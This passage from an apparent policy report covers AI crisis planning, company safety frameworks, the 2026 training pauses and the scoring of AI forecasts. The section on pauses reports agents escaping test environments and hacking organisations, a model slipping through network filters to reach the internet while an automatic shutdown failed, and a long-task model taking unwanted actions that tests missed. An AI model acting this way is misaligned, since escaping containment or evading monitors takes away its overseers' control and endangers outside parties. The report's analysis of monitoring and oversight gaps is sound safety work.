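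A model might also play the role that Adler found impossible better than a human could. It would not be a superintelligence either, but it could consider many more plans between turns than one person could. The organisers would need to try several models and sets of instructions, since a single model's choices could reflect the wording of its prompt as much as how an advanced AI would act.

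## How AI companies and other businesses plan for advanced AI

AI companies take part in exercises that others organise, such as the Army's, and also run their own crisis rehearsals, about which they publish almost nothing. Much more is public about their rules for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to train or release as usual, and events in 2026 tested several of those rules.

### Exercises inside AI companies

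In October 2026 Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet or even power and water. A swarm of AI agents might escape from a company's test environment, or someone might find a harmful use for an already available model.

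Most of the planning concerns politics. The planners expected Democrats to do well in the November midterm elections, and they assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster. They also think this would be hard, because Congress may lack the expertise, the economy depends on spending on AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download capable open-weight models. They are therefore mainly preparing by rushing to educate members of Congress. They see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

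There is a good argument for writing plans before a crisis. RAND's players repeatedly wished that somebody had done so, and legislators who have to learn what an open-weight model is during a blackout will probably write a poor law. But whoever writes the plan also decides what to leave out. Players in RAND's 1995 exercises adopted an idea that the organisers had given them, and a hurried Congress could do the same with a company's draft.

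Briefings can also backfire on the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic met members of a House committee in April 2026 to discuss models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). After a separate briefing on models that users had manipulated into ignoring their safeguards, the members who attended were more eager to regulate AI.

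OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published a script, a list of participants or an account of what changed afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether staff also rehearse the first hours of an attack, including who may switch off a model and who warns the power companies. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. Curi does not define "major" in the article, so the prediction will be hard to score.

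Companies have been more open about an exercise they held with the government. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a June 2024 simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published one in January 2025. The players in 2024 were mainly worried about attacks on AI systems, while the executives two years later were preparing for attacks by AI systems.

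### Safety thresholds as signposts

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules about dangerous abilities in its models. For each ability, the company sets a threshold, which serves as a signpost, and commits to certain precautions if a model reaches it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

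Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided from early evidence that its Astra model might meet this threshold.

OpenAI acted before it was sure. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already monitored training and tests in which its stronger models used tools. It then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model. Many jobs stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

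On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September.

The threshold worked as a signpost because staff treated a "maybe" as enough reason to act, but OpenAI had prepared its response less well. Under the 2025 version of the framework, it had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It had set the threshold in advance but left the safeguards for later, so it defined many of them in summer 2026, when the model already existed. By August it was rewriting the whole framework. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

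Anthropic reached a different conclusion that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. This condition is also a signpost, but a vague one, because safeguards can fail partially. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and the condition does not specify whether such a failure would require a pause.

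Capability thresholds also miss some dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access and used the failures to build new tests. A threshold for hacking ability would not have helped, because the problem was how the model tended to use its abilities.

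OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a related gap. It covers released models, but it covers models used internally in only some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Most of OpenAI's trouble in 2026 came from models it had not yet released to customers.

### Were the 2026 pauses planned?

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times between July and October, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November.

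| When | What the company stopped | What prompted it | What it had prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: staff access to the model for long tasks | Failures in internal use | Tests, which missed the failures |
| July–August | OpenAI: some work with code and internet tools, then two weeks of reinforcement learning | An agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early evidence about Astra | A threshold for Astra's abilities |
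| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | A model reached the internet from a restricted environment | An alarm, an automatic stop and a 30-minute rule |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident | A public argument for slowing down |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI gave two reasons for interrupting it in the summer, the break-in and the evidence about Astra. The break-in probably mattered more at first. On 30 July, a week before OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training.

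After the summer, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not.

An incident on 20 September tested this procedure. A research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, about two hours longer than OpenAI's rule allowed, until someone stopped it by hand.

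The delay was partly due to the team's confusion about whether to pause, which 罗 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*. The company had also left this training environment out of a separate system that monitors for the kind of network traffic the model used. A tabletop exercise can be an inexpensive way to find both gaps. If the on-call team had talked through an alert like this one, somebody would probably have asked who had the authority to stop the run.

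OpenAI had also not settled how a pause should end. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. In the same week it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. These were early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to make them formal when it ended the pause three days later. This made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the company had met its own criteria for continuing such runs.

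In November OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and it is built to cut off output if the system itself breaks down. This is a sensible response to the failure of the automatic shutdown. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop, and that decision was part of the problem in September. OpenAI could measure how long the decision takes by sending the on-call team a realistic alert without warning and timing the order to stop. It could easily repeat this drill every few months and publish the times.

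Anthropic's delay was the least improvised of the four. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on 12 September calling for AI companies to pace their work. He proposed permanent outside inspectors, capability limits with mandatory checkpoints across American companies, and perhaps limits on training compute and on the use of AI in AI research. In late November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model until January, to improve security and alignment. The delay followed from the position he had stated, but no published threshold required it. Outsiders can't tell what findings would have lengthened the six-week delay or made it unnecessary.

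### Critics and the companies' reasons

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's slowdowns a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The September pause supports his complaint, since OpenAI had planned far better for detecting a problem than for recovering from one.

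Other critics doubt the companies' motives. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections. Some critics suspected that the companies wanted rules that would suit them, and others asked why they needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa dismissed an earlier call by Anthropic for a way to slow AI and said that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

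The companies reply that no company can hold back for long while its rivals continue. Anthropic argues that a pause would last only if all the leading developers joined and could prove they had slowed down. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement would be difficult. Coordination also has legal risks, and TechSpot reports that the executives' calls for a slowdown have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

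The reply is convincing for long pauses but weak for short ones. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for eleven days without waiting for anyone else, and was still among the leaders afterwards. A company that could do that could also have written down beforehand what would start and end the pause.

The companies have hardly defended their secrecy, but some reasons for it are easy to think of. A detailed script for an attack on a water system could help an attacker, and a list of known weaknesses could be used in court or by the senators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Staff may also speak more freely in private. These reasons don't rule out publishing a summary. RAND publishes what its players lacked without explaining how to carry out the attack. OpenAI has also published an incident report on its September failure, which was surely more embarrassing than an account of a rehearsal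 would be.

A practical first step would be for OpenAI to let one of the outside assessors it admitted in November watch a crisis exercise and report which decisions staff struggled with. The public would learn something useful, and the company could keep the script private. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring under agreed rules on publication.

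### Scenarios and loss estimates from other businesses

Businesses outside the AI industry mostly plan for how AI will affect their own markets. Shell, whose planners made scenarios famous in the 1970s, published energy scenarios in 2025 that include one called Surge, in which AI speeds up economic growth. An energy company mainly needs to know how much power and fuel a richer world with many data centres would use, so Shell's planners did not have to work out who controls the AI models or whether they are safe.

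In January 2026, the World Economic Forum published four scenarios for jobs in 2030. They differ in whether AI improves gradually or exponentially and whether most workers have the skills to use it. In the scenarios where AI improves exponentially, growth is rapid if most workers have those skills, and there is mass displacement of workers if they don't.

A personnel director can quickly understand this grid and see which training decisions matter. But the Forum's design barely accounts for disasters. An employer could prepare well for all four futures and still have no plan for a week without internet access or payments, a disruption close to what the AI executives expect.

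Insurers could help fill this gap. The US federal government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers, and for years it has required them to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The Federal Reserve similarly tests whether banks could survive a hypothetical recession.

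Officials could write a scenario in which AI agents disable a large cloud provider for three days. Each insurer would search its policies for customers who depend on that provider, estimate the claims and report a total. Officials would add up the totals and see whether any insurer would run out of money. Unlike an ordinary tabletop exercise, this would produce a numerical estimate of the losses, made by firms that lose money if they underestimate the danger.

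To set a price, an insurer needs to know how likely the attack is as well as how much it would cost. If the invented attack would cost insurers $30 billion, the average annual cost is $300 million if the chance of such an attack is 1 per cent a year, and $30 million if it is 0.1 per cent. The exercise can't show which probability is right. Loss estimates for terrorism have the same problem, but they are still useful because the government can plan for its share of the bill without knowing the odds.

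A bigger difficulty is that insurers may exclude damage by AI from their policies. They would then report small losses even from an enormous disaster, and officials could mistake this for good news. The government should therefore ask each insurer to list the claims it would refuse as well as those it would pay. The refused claims would show which hospitals, shops and factories would have to cover their own losses. Most of them probably don't know they aren't insured for this.

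## Forecasting tournaments, surveys and models of AI progress

An insurer needs to know how likely an AI-enabled attack is, as well as what it would cost. Scenario writers and exercise designers usually do not give probabilities. Some Delphi panels do, but analysts rarely go back to score them. Organisers of forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many people and score each answer once the outcome is known. Other researchers survey AI specialists about advances that may be decades away, or build models that extend trends such as the growth of computing power.

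### Writing a question that can be checked

A forecasting question consists of an event, a deadline and rules for "resolving" the question, or deciding whether the event happened. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, shows how many details a writer has to settle. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and the writer defined gold as roughly the level of the top 50 contestants. The AI had to work within the students' time limits but could receive the problems in ordinary or formal mathematical language. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. A success that took the AI a week, or that a company first announced in October, would not have counted. At one point traders put the chance at 52 per cent.

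AGI is much harder to define, so some question writers let a person or panel decide whether it exists. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. On its newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), it asks whether more than half the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defines AGI for them as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

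A vague question can be resolved by judges, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology. The institute asked LEAP's experts what share of panellists would later say that AI in 2030 matched a given scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. It first reported this as the probability of the scenario, and corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert who is sure the scenario won't happen, but expects 23 per cent of panellists to misjudge it, would give the same answer as one who thinks it has a 23 per cent chance.

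### How a tournament scores its forecasters

The institute's largest test of AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Members of a Delphi panel also exchange reasons, but they are seldom rewarded for accuracy.

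For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)² over all N questions

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. They therefore scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, on that outcome. A trader who said 52 per cent would have scored 0.23.

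Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20 per cent chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, which is 0.16. Rounding down to zero looks more decisive but worsens the expected score to 0.20, because the forecast scores a full point in the one case in five when the event happens.

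Calibration is only part of accuracy. If ten of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 10 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives 50 per cent to twenty questions, including the ten that turn out "yes", and zero to the rest. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.05, and is much more useful because a ministry knows which twenty events to watch.

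In September 2025 the institute published results for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes it knew by then, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions were about AI's performance on the Olympiad and on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The table applies the Brier formula to the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

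| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Specialists' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| **Mean** | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, far better than either group. That comparison is a little harsh because the table lists only outcomes that happened, so o is 1 in every row. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have given some such outcomes 90 per cent and others 10 per cent, and would average about 0.33 over many of them. The four outcomes are also not four independent tests, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would have missed all of them.

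### What the 2025 check found

Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both kinds of question.

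The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The method of combining answers can matter a great deal when people disagree. If three people put the chance of a disaster at 1, 5 and 40 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is about 15, so an insurer using the mean would charge about three times as much.

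The forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Assuming that all technologies would arrive earlier than forecast, as AI advances did, would have made the energy forecasts worse.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose forecasts of humanity's long-term prospects to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The later check found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so a minister can't settle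 the dispute by picking the group with the better score.

Scores are also a poor test of very small probabilities. When an unlikely event fails to happen, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001, a difference too small to notice in an average. If a forecaster correctly gave 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of them happened. Nobody has 300 comparable AI catastrophes to ask about, so an insurer can't use a tournament to find out whether the true probability is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

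### LEAP: asking the same people every month

The institute launched LEAP in November 2025 with 339 experts, and it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. Because the organisers survey the same panellists roughly every month, they can see when individuals change their minds.

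In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's expected impact by 2040 for a second time, nine months after the first. The scale puts electricity at 8, as a "technology of the century", and agriculture at 9. The experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

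The same wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the AGI question. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the experts' median date, but that date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered only 80 per cent likely. This implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. On the same assumption, experts gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065, or about 60 per cent overall, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not falls in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. The superforecasters' median, also assuming AGI before 2100, was 2047.

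AI models nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. Panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's figures for 50 per cent success are longer. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but models will reach eight hours in early 2027 if this measure doubles every seven months, as the 50 per cent version has.

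Todd (2026) collects more cases in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists' forecasts were less optimistic, but models had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion in July.

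Todd's tally, made in October 2026, exaggerates the pattern somewhat because an early count finds underestimates first. Revenue can pass a December forecast in July, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until the year ends. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still turn out too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. However, the misses on FrontierMath are too large to be explained by the tally's date.

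Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The 60 per cent forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score does not reflect how far off the experts were on timing. Todd had given the event a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86.

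In recent waves, the organisers have asked how AI would affect society if it advanced at a given pace. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth wave, rapid progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from diseases that can't currently be eradicated, and ten more years of life expectancy. Analysts can score those answers only if progress turns out to be rapid.

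### Metaculus, markets and AI forecasters

Anyone can join Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and revise a forecast whenever news arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), RAND's April 2026 review of the field, reports that Metaculus's combined forecasts have been well calibrated on questions that have resolved. The platform's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That question sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, so the date is probably earlier than a survey of researchers would give.

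Real-money prediction markets reward accuracy but handle distant events badly, because traders must tie up their money until the question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 in twenty years if AGI exists by then. A trader who is certain that it will, and who could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, should pay no more than 46 cents. An official who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the trader saw only a 46 per cent chance of AGI.

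AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems on its benchmark from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared new models with human forecasts from 2024.

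Metaculus runs a contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

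AI systems could soon give ministries good forecasts on hundreds of narrow questions for very little money. Nobody knows whether these systems are as good at forecasting AI's long-run effects, for the same reason that nobody knows whether people are.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more specialists than a tournament does, but respondents answer only once and nobody scores their answers. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 per cent date had been 2060, 13 years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

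Analysts construct the 2047 date rather than taking a simple median of respondents' answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. For example, analysts must choose whether to merge the curves by the mean or the median, and this choice can move the date when respondents disagree.

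The wording matters even more. AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable, and they gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the answers should be close. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the later date includes economic deployment, but "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. More likely, people answer differently when they picture whole jobs, including their own, than when they picture tasks.

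The reviewers also define the earlier date inconsistently. Their summary describes it as the point when machines outperform people at every task, but a later chapter uses the much lower standard of machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the four researchers checked and revised it.

### Models that extend a trend

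Some forecasters work from measurements instead of opinions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when developers could afford to use it. Her model's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Later analysts put newer data on computing and algorithmic efficiency into similar models and got dates around 2030.

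An invented example shows how such a model works and why its results vary. Suppose AGI requires a training run 1,000 times larger than any so far. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, developers would reach the required size in a little over four years. If AGI required a run a million times larger than any so far, they would need about eight and a half years. If shortages of money or electricity cut growth to 1.5-fold a year, even the smaller run would take 17 years to reach. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI.

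Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's model, updated in April 2026, is similar. The results of these models depend largely on how much automation speeds up research, and outsiders have little data on this because AI companies keep their internal figures private.

The simplest approach is to extend a trend line, but the result can depend heavily on the latest data point, as METR's figures show. In December 2025, METR estimated that the best model could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about half the time. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach a 40-hour working week in autumn 2027. Starting instead from the February 2026 figure of 12 hours, the same trend reaches 40 hours in early 2027, about half a year sooner.

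Forecasters who extrapolate trends must also decide which trend to use. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and admits often forecasting a rate halfway between the old and new ones. The new rate held, so those forecasts were too low.

### Weaknesses that better scoring would not fix

The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Event forecast | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
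|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | 2060, asked in 2022 | 2047, asked in 2023 |
| Every occupation is fully automatable (AI Impacts) | 2164, asked in 2022 | 2116, asked in 2023 |
| AGI under Metaculus's rules | About 2070, in 2020 | About 2033, in early 2026 |
| Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists (assuming they do by 2100) | – | 2050, asked in 2026 |

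All the estimates that people have repeated have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues regard this as a fairly strong signal because it appears across independent methods, but the methods are less independent than that suggests. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and model builders all saw the same product launches and read one another's work. The reviewers themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The agreement is good evidence that AI has advanced faster than people expected, but weaker evidence for any particular date.

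Nobody can yet check the predicted dates for AGI, because it has not arrived. The reviewers cite a study of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. The researchers who answered 2047 in 2023 and the LEAP experts who answered 2050 in 2026 both gave dates 24 years ahead.

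Forecasting questions about test scores resolve quickly, but the tests become less informative over time. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86 per cent in 2023, close to human experts' 90 per cent. Leading models now have similar scores near the top. Some of the gain may have come from test questions appearing in the training data, since researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly and still learn little about what the model can do outside the test.

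Forecasts can also change the outcome. Gordon Moore, whose observation about the growing number of components on a chip became an industry target, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can likewise attract investment that brings it closer. If a warning leads somebody to prevent the event, the forecast counts as a miss, a problem forecasters share with horizon scanners.

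Sarma and colleagues add that decision makers have historically made little use of forecasts. They attribute this partly to the form forecasts take, because an official who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still does not know whether any particular action would change that chance. They recommend linking forecasts to decisions in advance, including by setting triggers for reassessing a plan.

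### Events without a question, and answers without a plan

A tournament covers only events that somebody thought to ask about. LEAP's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Even a perfect forecast on that question would have given no warning that OpenAI would stop training its strongest models in September 2026, because the company made the decision itself and it concerned training rather than release. A crisis exercise might have given warning, since players can raise problems that the organisers did not script.

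Question writers prefer events that are easy to check, which favours test scores and revenue over politics. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with strong records of forecasting AI earned them mainly on technical progress, while how AI turns out increasingly depends on politics, economics and culture. Tournament forecasts may therefore be most reliable on the subjects that officials can influence least.

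To decide how much to spend on a defence against an attack, a ministry needs to know how likely the attack is and how much the defence would reduce that likelihood. Suppose forecasters in a tournament give a 5 per cent chance to an attack that would cost £30 billion. A defence that cuts the chance by a tenth is worth up to £150 million, and one that halves it is worth up to £750 million. The tournament forecast doesn't cover the effect of the defence, so the ministry needs a separate estimate of it.

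Organisers use conditional questions to estimate how a policy would change a risk. For example, they ask for the chance of a catastrophe if governments restrict AI models, and again if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are hard for people too, because governments don't impose restrictions at random. Governments may restrict models because the risk already looks high, so the difference between the two forecasts may not reflect the effect of the restrictions.

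An accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about the effects of a policy. Suppose AI is dangerous in 200 of 1,000 possible futures, and governments restrict it in 160 of those and in 80 of the harmless ones. In the dangerous futures, restrictions halve the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, so there are eight catastrophes in the 240 futures with restrictions and four in the other 760. An accurate forecaster would say that catastrophe is about six times as likely if governments restrict AI, and a careless reader would conclude that the restrictions cause it.

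Organisers can reduce this problem by describing the state of AI identically in both questions, so that the restriction is the only difference. LEAP already asks for some forecasts under stated scenarios of AI progress. To use the technique on policy, a ministry would have to tell LEAP's organisers which measures it is considering, and they would need a pair of questions for each.

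## Earlier foresight documents checked against events up to 2026

Outlooks and scenarios seldom contain probabilities that can be scored, but readers can still check whether an old document would have prepared them for what happened. A fair way to do this is to fix a list of important developments first, then check every document for each one, noting whether it is mentioned, how much weight it gets and whether it is given a date.

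Two of the four documents predate ChatGPT. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a research unit in the UK Ministry of Defence, published the sixth edition of *Global Strategic Trends* in 2018, looking ahead to about 2050. The US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021. GO-Science wrote the other two, a set of scenarios published in 2023 and the set that replaced it in June 2026.

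### Five developments to look for

Fluent, general-purpose language models reached the public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By late 2025 about 800 million people a week were using it, according to GO-Science. The length of software tasks that AI agents could complete, as measured by METR, grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

In autumn 2026 AI began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture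 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

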